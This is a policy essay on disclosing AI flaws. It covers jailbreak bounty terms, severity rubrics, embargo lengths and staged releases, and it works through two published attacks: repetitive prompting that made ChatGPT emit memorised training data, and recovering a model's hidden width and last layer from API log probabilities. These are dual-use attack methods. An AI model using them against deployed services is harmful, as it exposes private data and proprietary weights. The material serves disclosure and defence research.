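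Anthropic offers better terms in its cyber programme. Anyone may report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the programme after the government restricted Fable 5. They describe the closed programme as covering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the terms Anthropic published in March mention only biological threats. A researcher with a chemical-weapons jailbreak would have to ask whether it qualifies.

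Hazard could explain part of the difference. A company can repair software that a cyberattack exploits, but advice on making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. That is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret for longer in biology, but not to forbid a researcher to say that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company fixed it in June.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly that compromise. Agreements would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Both men find jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from these changes, but the published terms of Anthropic's programme support their main complaint.

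### Grading severity

The developer usually decides how serious a report is, often using a rubric the finder cannot see. Anthropic, for example, pays on a sliding scale under an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. A company has reason to grade reports low, because a severe jailbreak is embarrassing and may be expensive. Finders have the opposite incentive, since a high grade brings them money and recognition.

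In summer 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
2. How many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
3. How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
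4. How easily could an attacker learn of it?

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the level if the scores understate the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to play down an awkward result, although the developer can still give low scores in the first place.

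The first question measures uplift, so the grade depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero on the fourth question, while one that is already public gets full marks. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but a company that set bounties by the total score would pay less to researchers who kept their findings confidential. It should base bounties on the other three scores.

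The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, and the company whose model failed may still score them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics for other dangers too, and to let finders appeal to an independent expert. A company's leadership could overrule the expert but would have to include the decision in published statistics.

### What a safe harbour covers

Testing a model's safeguards usually means asking it for material that the developer's terms forbid, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak also admits to breaking those terms. A safe harbour removes some of the risk of making that admission. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others.

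Those figures probably overstate the protection for people who find jailbreaks. A company normally promises not to sue over research its policy allows, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the promise may not apply to jailbreaks if the policy excludes them. A company can close this gap by stating that it protects good-faith testing of its safeguards even when it offers no reward for the results. It should specify in that statement what good faith requires, such as using one's own account, limiting harmful output and reporting promptly.

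A developer can promise not to sue a researcher, but it cannot exempt the researcher from criminal law or stop another developer from suing when the researcher tries the same method on that developer's model. A researcher who tests five companies' models therefore needs a separate promise from each.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

Several projects aim to spare finders from dealing with each company separately. Some already operate, while others exist only on paper.

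| Arrangement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Operates, mainly for software flaws, and accepts AI reports |
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement | In place among member companies, with no public figures on its use |
| FLARE-AI | Public demonstration that delivers reports to a few organisations |
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Proposal, with some of its ideas tested at a hacker conference |
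| Independent clearing house for jailbreaks | Proposal |

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI, which they released in July, replaces these forms with one that has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It accepts any type of flaw. Longpre and colleagues attribute this breadth partly to a 2025 proposal for reports by outside researchers, made by a group with some of the same members. The tool suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report, and the finder chooses among them.

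One possible recipient is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its specialists review a report and, if it has merit, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign the flaw an identifier in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that users of an affected product can look it up.

FLARE-AI does not store reports, so attackers cannot steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it. But someone else has to follow up when a developer does not reply and check that fixes work. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

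Companies can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use the agreement regularly and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, a finder who tells one member cannot assume that the others will be warned.

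Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, includes an appeal process for rejected reports. The developer would first publish its model's purpose and known limits, and any unexpected behaviour outside those bounds would count as a flaw. The finder would submit samples for the developer to check. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without showing them to the finder.

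Under this definition, a model would have few flaws if its developer promised little. Cattell and colleagues give an example of a model whose developer states that it has no protections, which puts some attacks out of scope. They would let the panel consider common uses the developer did not list and recommend public disclosure of a serious problem outside the stated scope. The panel would often need that power for hazardous findings, because a developer should not be able to exclude weapons advice by declaring that its model has no safeguards against it.

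Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check who the finders are, grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that the developers support, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

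A clearing house would handle findings that transfer between models better than any existing arrangement, but it would hold a store of working jailbreaks that criminals and intelligence services would want. It would also depend on money from the companies it grades. Fixed contributions that a company cannot withdraw after a bad grade would help, as would a board on which developers are a minority. The identity checks would deter some finders, such as those who fear a lawsuit, so the clearing house would need a way to accept useful reports from people it cannot identify or pay.

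## Setting the length of an embargo and the stages of release

An embargo gives the affected developer time to repair a flaw before attackers can read about it. Ending it too soon exposes users to a published flaw that nobody has fixed, but if it lasts too long, attackers may find the flaw while users don't know to take precautions. The usual lengths come from software security, and researchers have since applied similar timetables to flaws in AI models, including one that exposed training data.

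### Where 45 and 90 days come from

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October that year it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, even if the vendor had no patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets that limit. The group thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a patch because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

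Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A vendor that commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline can have the extra time, but the team still publishes by day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

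Both groups chose their limits by judging what vendors could manage, not by measuring how fast attackers find the same flaws. Project Zero says only that rediscovery happens often enough to affect its policy.

A deadline matters because the vendor pays for a patch while its users bear most of the harm from delay, so a vendor that controls the timetable has little reason to hurry. Project Zero's researchers had let vendors set the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. Under the deadline, if a vendor is too slow, Project Zero publishes the unfixed flaw with a label recording that the vendor ran out of time. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details along with its own assessment of the refusal.

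Vendors have to believe the threat of publication, so exceptions must be rare. Project Zero lists 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, including 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 84.5% of 1,927 flaws within 90 days. They fixed 238 of the remaining 298 in the 14-day grace period, which suggests that they were working towards the deadline. Project Zero published the other 60 (3.1%) without a patch. These figures have no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without deadlines, so part of the gain in speed may have come at the expense of other fixes.

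The team argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because a typical report describes only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find a flaw without help. That argument is weaker in 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, turned public records of patched flaws into working attacks without human help. One attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The same work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

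### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing a flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, explained that one company's fix often reaches users only through another company's product. For example, a chip maker may repair its driver software, but phone users remain exposed until the phone maker includes the repair in an update. Phone makers who see the notice know to expect a repair.

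Willis does not expect the notices to help attackers, because they contain no technical details and everyone knows that complex software has flaws. He concedes that the notices bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws nobody else can fix. Google Project Zero was still updating its public list of notices on 3 November 2026.

Similar notices could help companies that build products on another developer's AI model. They would be riskier for jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can try prompts on a named chatbot, while finding a flaw in a chip driver takes specialist skill. A jailbreak notice could name the developer and the deadline without indicating what kind of harmful request gets through.

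### A formula for the risk of rediscovery

Suppose attackers rediscover a flaw at a constant rate and take m days on average. Each day, they have a chance of about 1/m of finding it if they haven't already. The chance that they have it by day T is then:

P(T) = 1 − e^(−T/m)

| Average time to rediscovery (m) | 14-day embargo | 45-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 78% | 95% |
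| 200 days | 7% | 20% | 36% |
| About 450 days | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| About 6,200 days | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The last two rows convert the 2017 estimates for software. Herr, Schneier and Morris's figure for Chrome (12.57% within 60 days) implies an m of about 450, and RAND's figure for a secret stockpile (5.7% in a year) implies about 6,200. On either estimate, a 90-day embargo was fairly safe. Both estimates predate language models that can find flaws, and there seems to be no later measurement of similar quality.

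Publication reveals a flaw to every attacker at once, so a high chance of rediscovery does not by itself justify publishing early. Suppose the mean time to rediscovery, m, is 30 days and the vendor needs T = 90 days to produce a fix. Under a 90-day embargo, attackers know about the flaw for an average of T − m(1 − e^(−T/m)) days before the fix, or about 61. If the finder publishes on day 14 and the fix still arrives on day 90, the average rises to about 79. Early publication reduces exposure only if it gets the vendor to finish before about day 73.

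With m at 200, attackers have the flaw for only about 18 days on average under the full embargo, so early publication would have to bring the fix forward to about day 31. Shorter embargoes therefore make the most sense when rediscovery is fast and the vendor could work faster under pressure.

The formula's rate is unlikely to be constant. At a constant rate, RAND's figure of 5.7% in the first year would imply 56% after 14 years, but RAND estimated 40%. This is probably because flaws differ in difficulty, so other people find the easy ones early and the hard ones stay hidden for decades. A new AI model could also raise the rate suddenly. The formula assumes that no attacker has the flaw on day 0, which is doubtful for a flaw that has been in popular software for years. It also treats one spy agency with the flaw as equivalent to thousands of criminals with it, although publication is much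 more likely to give the flaw to thousands of criminals.

Leaks add to the risk from rediscovery. If rediscovery takes 200 days on average and a leak would take 300, attackers get the flaw after 120 days on average, and the chance that they get it within 90 days rises from 36% to 53%. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with third parties, partly because it has seen sharing increase leaks and slow patches. CERT/CC shares reports in advance with trusted people who can help find a solution. CERT/CC's approach is hard to avoid for a jailbreak that affects several developers, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, which is a reason to set an earlier deadline.

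### Whether language models make embargoes pointless

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley raised this question on oss-security, a mailing list about the security of open-source software, in the same thread as Bagnall's estimate for Samba. Stanley's projects were receiving a seemingly endless stream of reports from researchers using language models. He worried that the companies running the models would train them on the researchers' conversations, and that other users could then learn of the flaws. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws.

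Bachmeyer (2026) agreed that people should treat these flaws as already public, since attackers can find them with the same models that defenders use. He added that using a cloud-based model to write the fix breaks the embargo, because attackers would have a strong motive to break into a service that held so many unfixed flaws. He considered a model on the maintainer's own computer acceptable.

Dahlman (2026) was less worried about training, because flaws reported to these lists can stay under embargo for at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a large model. He thought it mattered more how the finder discovered the flaw. A small free model on a home computer might have found it, or Anthropic might have spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search. He also argued that dropping embargoes would interrupt maintainers with emergencies without getting fixes written any faster,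 and that language models have made it easier to report flaws without making it equally easy to fix them.

Dahlman's distinction is the most useful point in the exchange because it gives maintainers a rough way to estimate m. If a free model finds the flaw on its first attempt, m may be a few days. If finding it takes an expensive search, m is probably larger, although it will shrink as models become cheaper. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. An attacker who didn't know which run would succeed would have to pay for most of them, which would deter a hobbyist but not a government or a successful criminal group.

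The evidence is stronger for Bagnall's other point, that language models help attackers turn patches into working attacks. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* gives a similar warning, and the Mythos demonstration supports it. Anthropic's observations concern its own models and don't show how soon criminals actually attack. But they make the 30 days that Project Zero allows after a fix look less protective, since an attacker can study the patch without waiting for the explanation. Project Zero had already argued for publishing promptly because attackers have the resources to take patches apart, while most defenders need someone to explain the risk.

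A developer that repairs an AI model on its own servers avoids much of this problem. The repair reaches all its users at once, and attackers cannot download and study the repaired model, only test it from outside. Extra time for installing patches is therefore mostly unnecessary, unless other developers' models still have the same flaw.

### Reporting thousands of flaws at once

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. They described a few patched flaws in detail and most of the others only in general terms.

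Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of sharing details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, though the company generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. For a critical flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator and publish at the deadline.

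By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. It had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, and warns that these may include false positives. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had produced, and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report.

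The 90-day clock starts only when Anthropic sends a report, but attackers can find a flaw while it waits for review. When VulnCheck, a security company, examined the backlog, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of about 23,000 candidate flaws in roughly 60 days. At that pace, reporting the rest would have taken about 2.4 years. Even at the Chrome study's slow rate of rediscovery, someone else would have about an 85% chance of finding a real flaw at the end of that queue before Anthropic reported it. Embargo policies should therefore count the days since discovery as well as the days since the report.

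Sending every report immediately would not solve this, because many open-source maintainers are volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle. A deadline can push a company to assign more engineers to a fix, but it doesn't give volunteers more free time. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a manageable pace with each project and include a suggested patch where it can. Outsiders would need to know what share of flaws maintainers fixed within 90 days to judge whether Anthropic's deadlines work. Project Zero publishes this figure for the flaws it finds. Outsiders can't work it out from a total that combines old reports with last week's, which maintainers haven't yet had 90 days to fix.

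Anthropic also widened the audience in stages. At first, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic began letting them share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The partners had asked for the confidentiality terms themselves, according to Tech Brew.

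### Proving later what someone knew

In April, readers could not check most of Anthropic's claims, so Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of the documents describing some of the flaws, much as Partnership on AI had suggested for delayed papers. A hash function always turns the same document into the same short string of characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. With a good function, nobody can recover the document from the string or produce a second document with the same string.

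Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of these commitments, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. The process has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a file in a fixed format with the project, the dates, the severity ratings, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.
2. It computes the file's hash and publishes it in the ledger.
3. It adds some details, such as the severity ratings, after it has told the maintainer.
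4. When the embargo ends, it publishes the file, and anyone can compute the hash and compare.

A match proves that the file existed when the hash first appeared in public, but not that the finding is correct or important. Carlini and colleagues note that the committed files could even be empty. The dates in the ledger aren't reliable evidence on their own, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. An independent copy of the page, such as one in a web archive, is better evidence of when the hash appeared.

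Someone could also commit to many claims and reveal only the ones that turn out well. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes makes this easier to notice, because withdrawn entries stay visible. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only its hash and date and cannot check what the claim was.

A researcher who discovers a hazardous capability in a model in March could publish a hash of her document then, and use it in December to prove what she knew. She should add a long random number to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, if the document is one predictable sentence, such as a statement that a named model passed a named test, an outsider could hash likely sentences until one matched. A hash can't force anyone to publish the document, so an outside party should hold a copy with a date for its release. Otherwise, a company could commit to an incident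 report and never release it.

### GPT-2's four stages

When there is no patch to wait for, a developer may release a model in stages to learn about the risk and let others prepare. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide such a plan into three choices: what to release, when, and to whom.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced that the company would withhold the trained model over concerns about malicious use and release a much smaller version. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Versions with more parameters generally produced more convincing text.

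| Parameters | Public release in 2019 | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, lists the misuses the company feared: fake news, impersonation by email, and automated spam and abuse on social media. OpenAI hoped to study each size of the model before releasing the next. It shared the unreleased full model with four research institutions, which studied how persuasive its text was, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how easily software could detect its output.

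By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Before OpenAI released its largest model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling led the work, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The team argued that delay could work only if the model was hard to reproduce, which it was not, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. They also said they had tried several times, without success, to contact GPT-2's creators about technical details.

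OpenAI released the full model in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the August version's. But researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models anyway. Larger models were already public by then, but OpenAI completed the planned stages to give the field a full test case.

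Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after OpenAI's announcement that many academics in the field thought the company was holding the model back to generate media hype. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding it was either futile or a disingenuous media strategy. In its own account, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was right but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. By contrast, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was a useful experiment.

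The announcement brought OpenAI attention, but that doesn't establish why it withheld the model. Its later release of the full model suggests that it didn't want to keep the technology for itself, but it may still have been seeking publicity. It is also impossible to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because there would probably have been little misuse either if the delay worked or if GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The staged release did produce evidence that OpenAI used, such as the credibility scores. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it if they report unflattering results.

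A leak can also end a staged release early. Stability AI first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion through an online service, planning to release the weights later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A plan with months between stages therefore needs security that can prevent leaks for that long.

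### Ending an embargo

Before sharing the method, the finder and the developer should agree on what will end the embargo and what the finder may publish in each case.

| Event | Reasonable response for an AI finding |
|---|---|
| The developer fixes the flaw | Check the fix, give other affected developers a short fixed period, then publish |
| The agreed date arrives without a fix | Publish that the flaw exists and how serious it is, and decide separately about the method |
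| Someone leaks the finding | Warn users at once, but don't add details that the leak left out |
| Attackers start using it | Shorten the deadline to about a week and tell users how to protect themselves |

CERT/CC also treats a vendor's silence, bad faith or denial as grounds for early release. Publishing a fix for open-source software can itself reveal the vulnerability, and Project Zero considers a public source-code patch roughly equivalent to disclosure.

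An embargo can also fail by never ending. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default for disclosing flaws the company finds in other people's software, although OpenAI reserves the right to publish, for example when doing so is in the public interest. The company expects its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix. That is a fair reason for longer deadlines, but when Project Zero's researchers reported bugs without any deadline, they waited more than six months for many fixes and never received others.

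An embargo that lasts "until the developer has solved jailbreaks" will probably outlast the model. A series of short extensions can also make an embargo permanent, because waiting another month usually looks safer than publishing tomorrow. The parties can prevent this by agreeing at the start on a maximum number of extensions and requiring the developer to give a public reason for each one.

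## Two disclosures worked through: extracted training data and a stolen model layer

Between July 2023 and March 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found two ways to extract information from commercial language models that the developers meant to keep private. One recovered text from ChatGPT's training data, and the other recovered part of a model itself. Eight people worked on both projects. Both teams told the affected developers before publishing, but they made quite different decisions about permission and redaction.

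### Memorised text in ChatGPT

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and it memorises some passages that it can repeat word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a passage "extractably" memorised if someone without the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. They call a passage "discoverably" memorised if the model completes it when prompted with its real opening. Discoverable memorisation is easier to test for, but the tester needs some of the training data.

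ChatGPT at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. In a simple attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to copied passages, compared with about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that is not a chatbot. The team then found that a certain kind of repetitive request made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. Some of this text was training data, which ChatGPT emitted about 150 times as often as under earlier attacks.

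OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team needed another way to tell whether the model had copied a passage or invented it. They combined four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte dataset, indexed it, and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens with the model's output. To choose that length, they checked news articles written after the largest collections were complete and found that, apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure to be safe.

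An exact match of that length is therefore strong evidence of copying, but the method misses a lot of memorised text. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, only 70 of which they had matched using their own dataset. Neither method can detect text that was never public, so the count leaves out what may be the most sensitive memorised text.

The team extracted more than 10,000 unique passages with $200 worth of queries. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. Others included poems, code and the contact details of dozens of people. Of the outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

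The total amount of memorised text is much less certain. A standard statistical method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million 50-token sequences, but Nasr and colleagues considered this a very poor estimate because they had so few samples. They guessed, from a comparison with an open model they could query far more, that the total was in the hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

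### The report to OpenAI and the 90-day wait

According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. The team understood it only on 31 July, when they found that long stretches of the output also appeared in a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August, waited the customary 90 days, and published on 28 November. They also sent drafts to the makers of the openly available models in the study, such as LLaMA and Mistral, although they knew of no other production model vulnerable to the ChatGPT attack.

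In early August, before OpenAI had the report, several other people independently discovered the same trick, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. They did not realise that the strange output was training data. The embargo therefore protected the explanation more than the method. That may have been enough, because someone who thinks a chatbot is producing nonsense has no reason to spend $200 collecting it. But anyone who pasted a few sentences of the output into a search engine could have discovered that it was training data.

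The published paper withheld very little. It described the method, included a complete transcript of one interaction, and reproduced the 100 longest passages the team had recovered. Nasr and colleagues thought publication was safe by then, and they thanked OpenAI for working with them to mitigate the flaw.

Other people's tests gave mixed results. ChatGPT refused when reporters tried the attack for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that its own test still had some success with a version of the model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *ChatGPT leaking data*, describes extracting training data from ChatGPT in some cases in December. These tests were informal, and output that looks like training data may be invented,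 but the results suggest that the repair had not reached every version of the model. The team's disclosure statement doesn't mention Microsoft, which may have had to install the repair itself.

OpenAI had made no public statement about the report when CPO Magazine covered it, so customers had to rely on the researchers and on journalists' experiments to learn whether the problem was over.

### Blocking an exploit and removing a flaw

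The team's blog post distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, from an exploit, which is a particular way to take advantage of it. ChatGPT's vulnerability was that it had memorised training text and could stop behaving like a chatbot. The repetitive request was one exploit. OpenAI could block that request with a filter or train the model to refuse it, but the text would still be in the model, and a completely different request might extract it.

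In a further experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of 1,000 long passages it had already emitted. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. Both models had evidently memorised the same text, and ChatGPT's additional training mostly hid it. An evaluator who ran only this standard test on ChatGPT would have concluded that it leaked little training data. The team recommends testing the underlying model as well as the finished product, but only the developer can give evaluators access to the underlying model.

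Removing memorised text is much harder than blocking a request. Nasr and colleagues found that deleting duplicates from the training data only slightly reduced the total amount of memorised text in Pythia, a family of open models, even though models are more likely to memorise text they see repeatedly. Even a developer that knew how to remove the text would probably have to retrain the model, which would be hard to do in 90 days.

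An agreement to publish "when the flaw is fixed" is therefore ambiguous. The developer may consider the flaw fixed once the reported request stops working, while the finder expects the memorised text to be gone. They should specify which repair ends the embargo, and the developer should tell users which one it has made. For ChatGPT, it was reasonable to publish once the request was blocked, because removing the memorised text could have required a new model.

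### How a model's outputs reveal its last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), relies on some fairly simple algebra. Just before a language model chooses its next token, it has summarised the text so far as a hidden vector, h, which is a list of d numbers. Its last layer is a matrix, W, with d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives a score for every token:

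z = Wh

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Developers often keep d secret because it indicates how large the model is. The value of d is much smaller than the vocabulary size. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a d between 4,096 and 8,192.

Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and d = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

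| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| C | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that C's scores equal A's minus B's. The scores for any further prompt will also be some combination of A's and B's, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. A matrix Q made from the lists of scores therefore has rank 2, however many prompts the outsider tries.

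The same holds for a real model. If H is the matrix of hidden vectors, then Q = WH, so the rank of Q cannot exceed d. It equals d if the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is redundant.

Computers usually find the rank from a matrix's singular values, which measure how far the data spread in each independent direction. For the table they are about 6.7, 3.9 and 0. Two are non-zero, so d = 2. Rounding errors in a real model turn the zeros into tiny numbers, so Carlini and colleagues look for the point where the values suddenly drop. They also need more than d outputs, because with prompts A and B alone, both singular values would be non-zero even if d were 3 or 4.

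The researchers first tested the method on six open models whose sizes they knew. For a version of Pythia with d = 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with the number of queries but stopped at 2,048. The estimates were right to within one for five of the models. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768. They found that this model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

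The outputs also reveal most of W. In the toy case, putting A's and B's scores side by side gives a matrix with four rows and two columns, which is W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. The attacker can find W only in an unknown coordinate system, because a model with a different W and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would produce identical scores.

### Stealing a layer with permission

The team knew of no commercial service that showed customers every token's score. OpenAI's interface gave the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could work out all the scores by combining both features over many queries. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable.

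OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width (d) | Cost to find d | Cost to recover the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper's text says that both attacks worked on all five models, but its results table marks layer recovery as not carried out on three of them, to protect the weights. The table is more specific, so the safer reading is that the team recovered the layers of only ada and babbage.

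OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The team also confirmed that the recovered layers were nearly identical to the real ones, after allowing for the unknown coordinates. This is much stronger evidence than outsiders usually have about a secret model. Nasr's team needed three weeks of computing time to match ChatGPT's output against web text, and could still establish only a minimum.

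The team published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002, which OpenAI had retired, and withheld those of the two newer models at OpenAI's request. They deleted all data from the attack. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, along with several others in case a variant worked there.

Withholding the two widths achieved little. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* in the same month. They estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. The estimate was unconfirmed, but competitors could now look up roughly how large the model was. Carlini and colleagues cite the parallel discovery as a reason to publish, since attackers could presumably have found the weakness too.

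OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before publication. The paper says the changes block the attack or make it more expensive and resemble its suggestions, but it doesn't specify exactly what each company did. One suggestion was to stop customers from using the two features in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Others were to remove score adjustments altogether, add noise to the outputs, or limit the number of adjusted queries. All of these have drawbacks for customers who used score adjustments for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output to a fixed format.

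These changes, like the block on ChatGPT, leave the underlying weakness in place. The attack works because the last layer turns a short list of numbers into a long one, as it does in nearly every language model. A developer could break this pattern by adding another layer, but that would be inefficient. Restricting the interface is probably more dependable here than for memorised text, because the developer controls every route to the scores and there are far fewer routes than possible prompts.

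### The two sets of decisions

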